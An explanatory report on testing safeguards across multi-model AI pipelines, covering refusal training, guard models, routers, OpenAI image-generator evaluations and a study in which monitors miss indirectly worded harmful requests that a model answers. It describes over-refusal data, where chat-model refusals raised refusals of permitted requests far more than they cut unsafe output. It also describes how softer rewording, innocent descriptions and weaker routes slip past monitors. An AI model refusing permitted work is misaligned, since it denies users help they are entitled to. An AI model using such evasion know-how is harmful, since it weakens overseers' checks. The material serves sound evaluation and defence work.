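# Does one model's safety training protect a system built from several models? Testing safeguards across whole pipelines

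## What a multi-model pipeline is and what a safeguard in it can cover

A multi-model pipeline is a system in which two or more calls to AI models contribute to, route or screen one final output. When a customer types a question into a shop's chat window, one model may sort the question, another write the reply and a third check it. The calls can also all go to the same model. AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) mentions a Google benchmark result that took 32 calls to Gemini. The scaffold is the code and prompts that divide the work, call the models and join the results.

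Developers protect these systems with safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop harmful output, such as refusals trained into a model, a separate screening model, a filter, or a review of suspicious accounts. Most safeguards operate at one model or one point in the pipeline and can only act on what passes through it. Training one model to refuse dangerous requests therefore may not make the whole product safer.

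### Refusals and monitors

A large language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to decline requests. Refusal, the model's own trained behaviour of declining a request, comes from later training. In the simplest version, developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and here it adjusts the model's internal weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply to that kind of query. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) lists another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, add two variants: training on written-out reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and preference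 optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers.

OpenAI has moved away from training models either to comply or to refuse. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a reward function that penalises answers for breaking the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise scores them on helpfulness. A model trained this way may withhold dangerous details but still give general guidance, so anyone counting refusals has to decide how to count partial answers.

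All of these methods teach a model how to respond to text. Xue and colleagues argue that models learn "refusal triggers", cues in the wording of the training queries, and that models also refuse innocent questions because some of these cues are harmless. The same mechanism suggests that a model has little basis for refusing when the text it receives shows no trace of a harmful purpose, a weakness that matters a good deal in pipelines.

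A monitor, also called a guard model, is a separate classifier or model that reads requests, outputs or internal activations and flags the harmful ones. Traditional monitors learn from thousands of labelled examples of safe and unsafe content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that instead take a written policy along with the content to judge, and return a verdict with their reasoning. Other monitors read activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes a conversation, instead of text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes probes of this kind.

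A monitor's verdict has an effect only if the scaffold acts on it, for example by blocking the answer or passing the exchange to a slower, more accurate monitor. Large developers use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists a safety-trained model, activation classifiers that can interrupt an answer, scans of outputs in certain conversations, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

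Evaluators nevertheless tend to score each of these parts alone. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) separates benchmarks of guardrails, which grade a monitor's verdicts, from benchmarks that send unsafe requests to a target model and record whether it refuses. OpenAI ran the main harmful-request tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) "on the model without system-level safeguards" to check the model's underlying behaviour. This is sensible, because if a monitor catches every bad answer, a tester can't tell whether the model underneath is getting worse. Testing the model alone is also practical, because the company that trains it often doesn't know what others will connect it to. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it,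 and a client developer adds guardrails and company knowledge. Each can generally see only the part it manages.

A score describes the system tested. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that this system may be a bare model or an agent complete with its scaffold and guardrails, and that the whole composition may become one component of something larger. A refusal rate measured on the bare model doesn't necessarily hold for the larger system.

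### Five ways of combining models

Models can work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of writing marketing copy and then translating it. The writing model receives the customer's brief. The translating model produces the final text, but it receives only the finished copy and cannot check what the customer asked for unless the scaffold passes the brief along. A later model may also review an earlier one's work. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* announces a Copilot feature in which Anthropic's Claude reviews responses by OpenAI's GPT before delivery. The feature's stated purpose is quality, and a reviewer told to improve a draft may or may not object to a harmful one.

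One model can screen another's inputs or outputs. A shop's chatbot might answer customers while a second model checks their messages for abuse. The answering model receives the original request, and what the monitor receives depends on where the developer puts it. An input monitor receives only the request, so it can't check the answer before the customer sees it. An output monitor can block the answer, but if it receives only the answer, it lacks context. Anthropic moved to a classifier that reads both the request and the answer because some outputs look harmless until they are read alongside the request.

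A router picks one model among several. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that chose in real time between a fast model for most questions and a deeper reasoning model for hard ones. Only the router and the chosen model receive the user's request, and the chosen model writes the answer. The router is a safety component, even if nobody designed it as one, because it determines which model's refusal training applies. Some routers are designed for safety. The Decoder reported on a ChatGPT router that moved single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model.

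Screening and routing can also be combined. On several Claude models, a safety classifier can decline a request, and a developer can arrange for another Claude model to answer it instead, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. (That page calls the classifier's decision a "refusal", but it is a monitor's block and may have nothing to do with the model's own training.) After a handover, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so which model receives a message depends partly on what came before it. Evaluators have already had to decide whether to count the fallback model's answers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included them in its results for Claude Fable 5, while Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. UK AISI's testing tool Inspect records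 which model served each answer, according to its documentation page *Fallbacks*.

Several models can contribute to one answer. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) describes Perplexity's Model Council, which sends the full question to three models and has a separate model review their results and combine them into the final answer. Microsoft's support pages describe a feature of the same name that shows the user each model's full report alongside a summary, so the summarising model can't remove anything from what the user receives. In other pipelines, a central model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into pieces, hands them to worker models and assembles what they return. Only the orchestrator has the original request. Each worker gets a fragment, and if it refuses, its refusal goes back to the orchestrator as another result to handle.

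Finally, a user can carry outputs from one provider to another. For example, someone might ask one company's chatbot to plan a children's story, have a second company's chatbot write it from the plan, and give the text to a third company's image generator for pictures. The user acts as the scaffold in this pipeline, which no company built. The user may well never type out the full request, in which case no model receives it. Each model gets only the part the user pastes in, each provider can screen only its own part, and the user makes the final decisions about the finished product.

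### Coverage, and three questions to keep apart

Coverage is the share of harmful requests, over all routes through a pipeline, that at least one safeguard stops. If route $r$ carries a share $w_r$ of the harmful requests, and the safeguards along it stop a share $c_r$ of those, then

$$C=\sum_r w_r c_r$$

Suppose 90% of harmful requests take a route where safeguards stop 99% of them, and the other 10% take a route where safeguards stop 40%. Coverage is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 93%, as long as the traffic keeps that split. If an attacker finds the weaker route and sends every request through it, coverage against that attacker is only 40%. An average over routes can therefore greatly overstate a system's protection when attackers can choose the route.

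The unit in this definition is the whole request, meaning what the user is trying to get. A tester who counts single calls may find each one harmless even when the request as a whole is harmful. $c_r$ can't be calculated from the separate scores of the safeguards on a route, because it depends on their joint failures, the cases where two of them miss the same input. A monitor adds little if it mostly catches requests that the model would have refused anyway. That is the reason for measuring its recall on answered requests, which is the share it flags of the harmful requests the model would answer.

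Suppose a council has three models that write drafts and a fourth that combines them. One of the three is aligned, meaning its safety training is intact. The other two are unaligned, meaning they never had safety training or somebody removed it. People who ask whether the aligned model "makes the council safe" may mean any of three questions.

An evaluator can determine whether the aligned model still refuses inside the pipeline by logging the model's reply at its own step and comparing it with the model's reply to the same request sent directly. The two replies can differ because a scaffold may reword the request, split it, or wrap it in instructions that the model's safety tests did not include.

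We can tell whether a model's refusal stopped the pipeline from answering only by checking the final output. The combining model in the council receives one refusal and two drafts, and it may write its answer from the drafts. In a chain where the scaffold halts at any refusal, the same refusal would prevent a final answer. Fallback systems are deliberately in between. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as less able to help a malicious user. Part of the protection therefore comes from the second model's limited capabilities.

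To test whether the aligned model's safety behaviour changes what the other models do, an evaluator has to run the group with and without the aligned model, keep everything else the same, and compare the others' behaviour. An objection in a shared conversation might lead the other models to decline as well. But an orchestrator might instead treat the refusal as a failed subtask, reword the subtask and give it to a different worker.

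In the council, the aligned model might refuse every harmful request while the combined answer fulfils every one. Its refusals might not change the other two models' drafts at all, since none of the three reads the others' work. A tester who logged only the aligned model's replies would report that every harmful request was refused.

### Why a test needs two rates

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the system fulfils. Many papers call it the attack success rate, and some developers instead report the share of requests that the model handled safely. For a pipeline, the rate has to be measured on the final output. A grader also has to decide what counts as fulfilling a request, since an answer can be on topic and still be useless to somebody with bad intentions.

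A system that refuses every request brings this rate to zero, because it never complies with a harmful one. Researchers therefore also measure the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly flags or refuses. When a model itself refuses harmless requests, they also call this false refusal or over-refusal. Measuring the false-positive rate requires a set of harmless requests, preferably including some that look suspicious. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, contains only harmful prompts, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

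The trade-off between the two rates is clearest in monitors that output a score. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent users, so monitors with different thresholds are hard to compare on detection alone. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of safe items, then compares how much harm each one catches.

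Even a small false-positive rate can cause many harmless requests to be flagged, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a monitor that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10,100 flags, more than 99% of them false.

Pipelines add places where a false alarm can stop a harmless task. If a scaffold splits one harmless task into ten calls, and a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate on each call can stop the whole task, then up to 10% of harmless tasks fail (about 9.6% if the errors are independent). A good scaffold can also reduce the number of false alarms that affect users. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the first monitor uses little compute, and its flags only send the exchange to a better monitor, so most of the first monitor's mistakes need not affect the user. As with harmful compliance, the rate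 that matters to users is the one measured at the end of the pipeline.

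## OpenAI's image generators: a generating model guarded by other models

In ChatGPT's image generator, one model generates the image and other models determine whether the user receives it. OpenAI tests the whole pipeline as well as some of its parts, so readers can use its published results to compare the effect of one safeguard with the pipeline's final output.

The most detailed figures are for Images 2.0, from April 2026, and Images 2.5, from September 2026. OpenAI launched their successor, Images 2.6, in November. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports current use of 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the company's developer interface. Images 2.6 has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, and the earlier versions' results shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

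### From request to picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks. Before a request reaches the image model, language models check it against OpenAI's policies and block it if it fails. OpenAI calls this step "upstream refusals", although a monitor blocks the request and the image model has no part in the decision.

A request that passes goes to the image tool, where a second safeguard, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks all the text and images that the tool is about to use. OpenAI trained this monitor to reason about the intent of a request and about the content policies. It considers the text and images together because they can be harmful in combination. For example, a photograph of a politician and an instruction to add a police car in the background are each harmless, but together they may produce a convincing fake of an arrest. If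 the monitor flags any input, the image model doesn't run.

Otherwise the image model generates the picture, and the same monitor examines it before the user sees it. This is the only check with access to the finished picture.

Generated images can also contain text, and a filter that checks only the conversation would miss instructions drawn inside an image. While preparing the previous version, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine images, such as infographics, that might help someone make dangerous substances. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough that they could possibly help a novice. OpenAI therefore wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, which the monitor applies to all of the tool's inputs and outputs. Automated systems and human reviewers also check conversations afterwards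 for biological misuse, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it.

The layered design goes back to 2023, when OpenAI connected its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. The language model GPT-4 talked to the user and wrote the prompts that DALL·E 3 received. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists ChatGPT's own refusals, classifiers and blocklists for text, a rewriting step that removed the names of public figures among other things, and classifiers for the finished images. Testers found that they could get forbidden pictures by describing them in innocent words. OpenAI concluded that checks on the input needed other layers behind them. (The testers used both ChatGPT and the developer interface, whose safeguards differed in some respects.)

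### The end-to-end test

For Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images that break its policies, ran them through the whole system, and automatically sorted the results into three outcomes: the system generated a safe image despite the prompt, blocked the request so that the user saw no image, or showed an unsafe image. OpenAI tested both image models in the release, Sunburst and Flare, and used Images 2.0 as the baseline.

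The whole system's harmful compliance rate, the share of prompts that ended in an unsafe image, was 1.09% with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image and 21.9% in a block.

The improvement from 1.64% to 1.09% may be chance. OpenAI compared each new model with Images 2.0 using McNemar's test, which pairs the two systems' results on each prompt and counts only the prompts where they differed. None of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, either overall or in any policy area. With so few unsafe images, though, the test could easily miss a real difference.

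The significant changes were all in the other two outcomes. Sunburst produced more safe images than Images 2.0 (77.0% against 75.2%) and fewer blocks (21.9% against 23.1%). OpenAI labels the block column "higher is better", which is hard to reconcile with these results, because a system that turns more bad requests into harmless pictures has fewer left to block. The 77% doesn't measure coverage either, because no safeguard stopped those requests and the pictures came out harmless. The published totals don't separate prompts that the system toned down from prompts that never worked very well.

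OpenAI warns that the automated labels may contain errors. Errors among the images labeled "safe" would matter most, because there are so many of those images. If one in a hundred of them were actually unsafe, the true rate of unsafe images for Sunburst would be about 1.9% instead of 1.1%.

The prompts were also a fixed set, so the test didn't measure how often someone could get a forbidden picture by rewording a request after each block. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from the blocks may do much better than that. The 1.09% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get unsafe images either, because the prompts were deliberately adversarial.

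The measured failure rate for Images 2.0 depends on the test. In OpenAI's April evaluation, the product's safeguards missed unsafe images in 27 of 3,112 cases, or 0.87%. In September, when OpenAI used the same product as a baseline, the rate was 1.64%. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed in between, and OpenAI controlled all of them, along with the policy that defines an unsafe image. An outside tester using different prompts could get a different rate.

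### Sexual content and wrongdoing

The overall figure does not show the large differences between policy areas. The last column of this table, calculated from OpenAI's percentages for Sunburst, gives blocked requests as a share of all requests that did not end in a safe image.

| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of non-safe outcomes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
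| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

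Someone who looked only at the safe images would conclude that sexual content was the system's worst area and wrongdoing one of its best. The rate of unsafe images shown points the other way. Almost none of the sexual prompts produced a harmless picture, but the safeguards stopped nearly all of them:

$$\frac{89.1}{89.1+0.52}\approx 99\%$$

For wrongdoing, most prompts led to harmless pictures. When they didn't, the safeguards did much less well:

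$$\frac{10.2}{10.2+2.86}\approx 78\%$$

OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but the likely one is that a monitor can usually detect sexual content in a picture, while a picture that helps somebody commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram or document.

Both results are approximate because of how OpenAI counts blocks. The column is headed "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but it includes any case in which the safeguards blocked the prompt and the user saw no image. The system stops some prompts before it draws anything, so nobody knows whether those images would have been unsafe. OpenAI had this problem with DALL·E 3, when it first trained an image classifier on images it had labelled according to their prompts and found that prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images.

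Unnecessary blocks make the safeguards look better at catching unsafe images than they are. The size of this effect depends on the counts, which OpenAI doesn't give by policy area. The smallest whole numbers that fit its percentages are 193 sexual prompts (20 safe images, 172 blocks and 1 unsafe image) and 245 wrongdoing prompts (213, 25 and 7). With these counts, if half of the blocks on sexual prompts were unnecessary, the safeguards would still have stopped 86 of 87 unsafe images, or about 99%. If half of the wrongdoing blocks were unnecessary, they would have stopped only 12 or 13 of about 20, or a little under two thirds.

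The other reason for caution is that the samples are small. On those counts, the 78% for wrongdoing is 25 out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 89%. For sexual content the interval is about 97% to nearly 100%, so the gap between the two areas is probably real. The gap isn't limited to Sunburst, since the same calculation for wrongdoing gives 74% for Flare and 80% for Images 2.0. The perfect score on extremism is less certain because it seems to rest on about 39 prompts. A system that showed unsafe images 5% of the time would pass all 39 in about one test out of seven.

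### Fewer bad images, and monitors that miss more of them

The April evaluation of Images 2.0 avoids the problem with blocks by letting the system generate images even where a safeguard would have stopped the prompt. A grading model then classified each image by the consensus of ten judgements, and OpenAI checked which of the unsafe images each safeguard would have caught. OpenAI ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search before generating an image.

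In standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 images (22.0%) broke the policies. The image monitor caught 87.3% of these, and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, because the prompt check caught 60 unsafe images that the image monitor missed. Both missed the other 27, slightly more than the 20 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. The image generator therefore produces forbidden images fairly often when somebody tries hard to get them, and other models keep most of those from the user.

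OpenAI says that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, using the same safe-completion approach that it uses for text. In thinking mode, 6.7% of the images broke the policies, less than a third of the rate in standard mode. The whole system was hardly safer, however, with 99.2% of the images either harmless or caught, compared with 99.1% in standard mode.

The safeguards caught a smaller share of the unsafe images that remained in thinking mode, 87.5% compared with 96.1% in standard mode. The prompt check's own catch rate fell from 77.2% to 47.8%. If the safeguards had still caught 96.1%, about 0.26% of the images in thinking mode would have been unsafe and undetected, rather than the actual 0.84%.

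| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the policies | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the image monitor | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe and undetected, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

This could have happened even if the monitors had not changed. A thinking model probably recognises the most blatant requests and handles them safely, and those are also the easiest for a prompt check to catch. The remaining unsafe images would then come from requests that look more innocent. This explanation fits the steep fall in the prompt check's score, but OpenAI published no test of it.

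Thinking mode produced so few unsafe images in the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, reaching 6,944 images. Some of the 464 unsafe images in the final count may therefore come from the same few difficult prompts, which weakens the comparison a little. Even so, a drop of almost nine points in the combined catch rate is a good reason not to assume that a monitor's score with one generating model will hold with another.

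### What the chat model's refusals add, and what they cost

Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card gives an over-refusal score, a measure of how often the system refuses harmless requests. OpenAI did publish one in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT.

In that pipeline, the chat model replied to the user and could refuse in the strict sense, by declining to start the image tool. If it started the tool, classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded images, and after generation a reasoning monitor and other classifiers checked the picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the checks around the image tool, used alone, with the same checks plus the chat model's refusals. An automated grader gave each version two scores, one for avoiding unsafe output and one for not refusing requests that the policies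 allow.

OpenAI tested its safeguards with three sets of prompts. The first came from outside testers who had tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It generated the second synthetically to cover each part of its policies. The third consisted of text prompts that reflected real use.

| Prompts | Safe score, without and with chat refusals | Score for not over-refusing, without and with |
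|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the synthetic conversations, the chat model's refusals cut the unsafe rate from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised over-refusal from 10.1% to 17.0%. Over-refusal therefore rose by more than eleven points for each point cut from the unsafe rate. On the outside testers' prompts, the ratio was about five to one. On the real-world prompts, the unsafe rate fell and over-refusal rose by only 0.3 points each.

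OpenAI measured the 0.6-point gain from the chat model's refusals with the other safeguards already in place, so it doesn't capture the whole value of the model's safety training. Later checks would presumably have blocked much of what the chat model refused. There is no score for the chat model's refusals alone, or for the image model without any safeguards. A product without the later checks might depend on those refusals far more.

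The average also covers very different policy areas. On the outside testers' prompts for violent, abusive or hateful images, the chat model's refusals reduced the unsafe rate from 8.6% to 4.8%, while over-refusal in that area rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. On the same testers' prompts for erotic content, the refusals reduced the unsafe rate only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. A developer could reasonably want the chat model to refuse more readily in one area than in another.

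OpenAI was trying to refuse less at the time. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by the company's head of model behaviour from the week of the launch, described a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards a more precise focus on real-world harm. By April 2026, OpenAI's description of the image safeguards listed dedicated safety classifiers in place of the chat model's refusals, and by September it listed policy checks by language models. The two cards don't show whether these turn away fewer harmless requests than the chat model did. At 4 billion images a week and one image per request, even the 0.3-point difference on the real-world prompts would come to about 12 million requests a week.

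## Monitors that catch what the model already refuses

OpenAI's image generator drew fewer forbidden pictures in its thinking mode, but the monitors around it caught a smaller share of the ones it still drew. Evaluators can measure this problem more directly in text models by separating the harmful requests the protected model would answer from those it would refuse.

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model, and the model refuses 900. A monitor in front of the model flags 850 of the 1,000, so its recall is 85%. If the monitor's misses had nothing to do with the model's, it would miss 15% of the 100 requests that the model answers, and 15 harmful answers would get through. But suppose 820 of the flags fall on requests that the model refuses anyway, and only 30 on requests that it answers. Then 70 harmful answers get through:

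$$100-30=70\quad\text{instead of}\quad 100\times(1-0.85)=15$$

The monitor's recall is 85% overall but 30% on answered requests. Even with 85% overall recall, a monitor could miss all 100 answered requests, because its 850 flags could all be on the 900 refused ones. A monitor with 60% overall recall would protect this product better if it caught 80 of the 100 answered requests.

### One request in three wordings

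In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured seven monitors' recall on answered requests. The test used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. For each request, one version was the benchmark's own wording, and a language model wrote the other two.

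The comparison depends on the three versions asking for the same thing. Two models, one of which had also done the rewriting, checked every set, and two people checked a sample of 100. One person judged the intent to be the same in 97% of the sampled sets, and the other in all of them. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit (88% and 83%), but they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Differences between the indirect version and the other two are therefore more reliable than differences between the direct and blunt versions.

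Only 14 of the 647 original benchmark wordings counted as indirect. A monitor's score on the published versions of these benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence of how well it handles indirect requests.

The protected model was Google's Gemma-4-31B. Karne drew eight replies to each wording of a request and counted the request as answered in that wording if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect wording, 71 in their direct wording and 12 in their blunt wording. It refused 344 requests all eight times in their blunt wording but answered each of them at least once in a softer wording.

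To check whether the softer versions were just milder questions that Gemma was right to answer, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request. Both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%), and two people who read a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful. The people judged whether an answer gave what the request asked for in a usable form, so their ratings don't show that the answer would help somebody more than a web search would.

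Four of the monitors read only the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three read Gemma's activations. Two of these are trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

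| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests | Passed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
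| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

As the wording got softer, Gemma answered more requests and every monitor flagged fewer. Within each wording, every monitor also flagged a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. Access to Gemma's activations didn't help much, since all three internal monitors did worse on answered indirect requests than every text monitor except Llama Guard 3.

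The two effects add up. Qwen3Guard's recall would be about 76% if an evaluator pooled all 1,941 wordings, but about 35% on the 423 that Gemma answered. It would miss about 275 of those 423, compared with about 100 if its misses were unrelated to whether Gemma answered.

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap was much wider on direct requests than on indirect ones. It caught 78% of the direct requests Gemma refused and 39% of those Gemma answered. On indirect requests, the figures were 63% and 55%, a difference that could be chance. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne took the majority verdict from three runs.

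AUROC, a common summary score, doesn't show most of this. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The attention probe had a high AUROC of 0.92 on indirect requests, but a harmful request can score above most harmless messages and still fall below a threshold that only one harmless message in a hundred exceeds.

Lowering the threshold helps some monitors a lot. With a false-positive rate of 10%, WildGuard passed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, although Llama Guard 3 still passed 272. Flagging one harmless message in ten would be acceptable in few products. The false-positive rate also depends on the traffic. The thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from a second collection. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of that collection, Qwen3Guard passed 330 of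 the 344 requests. Pairing two monitors helped little under a shared 1% limit.

Severity might explain the gap within each wording, if Gemma answers the less serious requests and the monitors flag the more serious ones. Karne pooled the text monitors and found the gap in all eight categories of harm among the indirect requests, so differences between categories can't fully explain it. Differences in severity within a category might still contribute, but they can't explain the effect of rewording, since the underlying request stays the same. The results also held up reasonably well with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best text monitor passed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only when they were worded more softly, though it showed no gap between the indirect requests Qwen refused and those it answered.

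### Why the model and the monitors miss the same requests

Karne's explanation is that both the protected model and the monitors treat explicit wording as evidence of harm. To test this inside Gemma, Karne took the average activations on 100 harmful prompts, subtracted the average on 100 harmless ones, and measured how far each request's activations lay along the resulting direction. Karne reports this harm score in standard deviations among harmless messages.

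Requests that Gemma refused had average scores between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording. Those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5. For the 344 requests where Gemma's decision to answer depended on the wording, the softest version it answered scored 3.8 lower on average than the blunt version. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to this score, so it was almost bound to flag the requests that Gemma refuses and miss those it answers.

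Qwen3Guard is a separate model, but a harm score built the same way from its activations also fell, by 2.1, as the wording of the same 344 requests softened. The two models can therefore have the same blind spot without sharing any weights. They may have learned it from similar training data, if those data contain as little indirect wording as the benchmarks do.

These scores only show a correlation, so Karne also ran a steering test, which changes a model's activations directly and leaves the text alone. From half of the requests, Karne calculated the average direction $e$ in which Qwen3Guard's activations move between the indirect and the blunt version, and the average length $s$ of that move. For the other half, Karne took the indirect requests that Gemma answers and changed their activations $h$ to

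$$h'=h+\alpha\,s\,e$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With no push, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests. It flagged 57% at $\alpha=0.2$, 91% at $\alpha=0.5$ and all of them at $\alpha=1$. A push of the same size in a random direction left the rate between 26% and 28%.

The blunt direction may contain information about harm as well as wording. Karne removed the part that pointed along the harm direction, and a full-strength push still raised the flag rate to 85%. Karne then calculated a new direction using only indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests, and that raised the rate to 96%. The second result is stronger evidence because nothing in those requests was harmful.

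However, the harmless direction also raised the harm score, by 3.8 at full strength, so wording and harm are hard to separate inside this monitor. The test also used only one monitor and one way of finding directions. It shows that bluntness alone can change Qwen3Guard's verdict, but not how many of the monitor's ordinary misses have that cause. Karne presents the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

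### Retraining a monitor, and what it costs

If wording misleads a monitor, training it on several wordings of each request should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests, kept the other 197 for testing, and reset the threshold for each version to give a 1% false-positive rate.

| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with a violent-sounding word flagged | Recall on 24 other test sets |
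|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original monitor) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with two additions | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly eliminated the misses, but the monitor then flagged one in six indirectly worded harmless requests. Every indirectly worded request in its training data had been labeled "unsafe". Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false positives, and recall on answered requests was still 89%.

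The retrained monitor still flagged too many harmless requests that contain a word associated with harm, such as a programmer's question about killing a computer process. It flagged 9.4% of them, up from 0.4%. The two additions in the last row, a further set of harmless requests containing such words and a penalty for scoring harmless requests differently from the original monitor, roughly halved this rate. They also lowered recall on requests that use persuasion from 36% to 23%.

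Karne tried a more common remedy for false positives, which was to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from an over-refusal benchmark, to the training examples in original wording. Recall on answered indirect requests fell to about 4%. The added requests tend to be indirect and close to a harmful topic, and they were all labelled "safe", so the monitor learned to classify requests in that style as safe.

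The 89% probably overstates how well the method works, because the test requests, though new to the monitor, came from the same benchmarks as the training requests and had been rewritten by the same language model. The 24 other test sets, 21 of which are variants of a single benchmark, better show how the method handles unfamiliar wording. Recall on those rose only from 44% to 55%. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's recall on indirect requests that the model answered even more, from 5% to 90%, but Llama Guard 3 then flagged 30% of the harmless requests containing a violent-sounding word, or 13% with the two additions.

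### Refusal wording in an answer

All seven monitors judge the request before the model replies. A monitor that reads the answer has more evidence, since a harmful answer may be explicit even when the request was not. But refusals also create a blind spot for output monitors.

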